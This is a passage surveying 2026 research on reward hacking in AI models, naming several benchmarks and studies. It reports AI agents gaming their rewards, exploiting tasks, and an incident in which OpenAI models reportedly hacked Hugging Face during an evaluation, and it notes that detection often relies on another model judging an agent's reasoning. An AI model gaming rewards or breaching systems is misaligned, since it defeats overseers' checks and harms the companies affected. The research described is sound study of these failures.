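By 2026, researchers were testing leading models for this behaviour, though most of the tests were for exploiting a task rather than rewriting the reward itself. *CheatBench* (2026) measures how AI agents game their rewards, and it cites several other new tests and an August report by the AI company Anthropic on training a misaligned model to seek reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys the problem and cites attempts to detect it from a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to measure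 how far models seek reward, which is close to the question Turner raised. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming tasks, cites reports of a July incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It also describes methods for detecting reward hacking as still underdeveloped, because they often rely on another language model to judge afterwards, from an agent's reasoning, whether it cheated.
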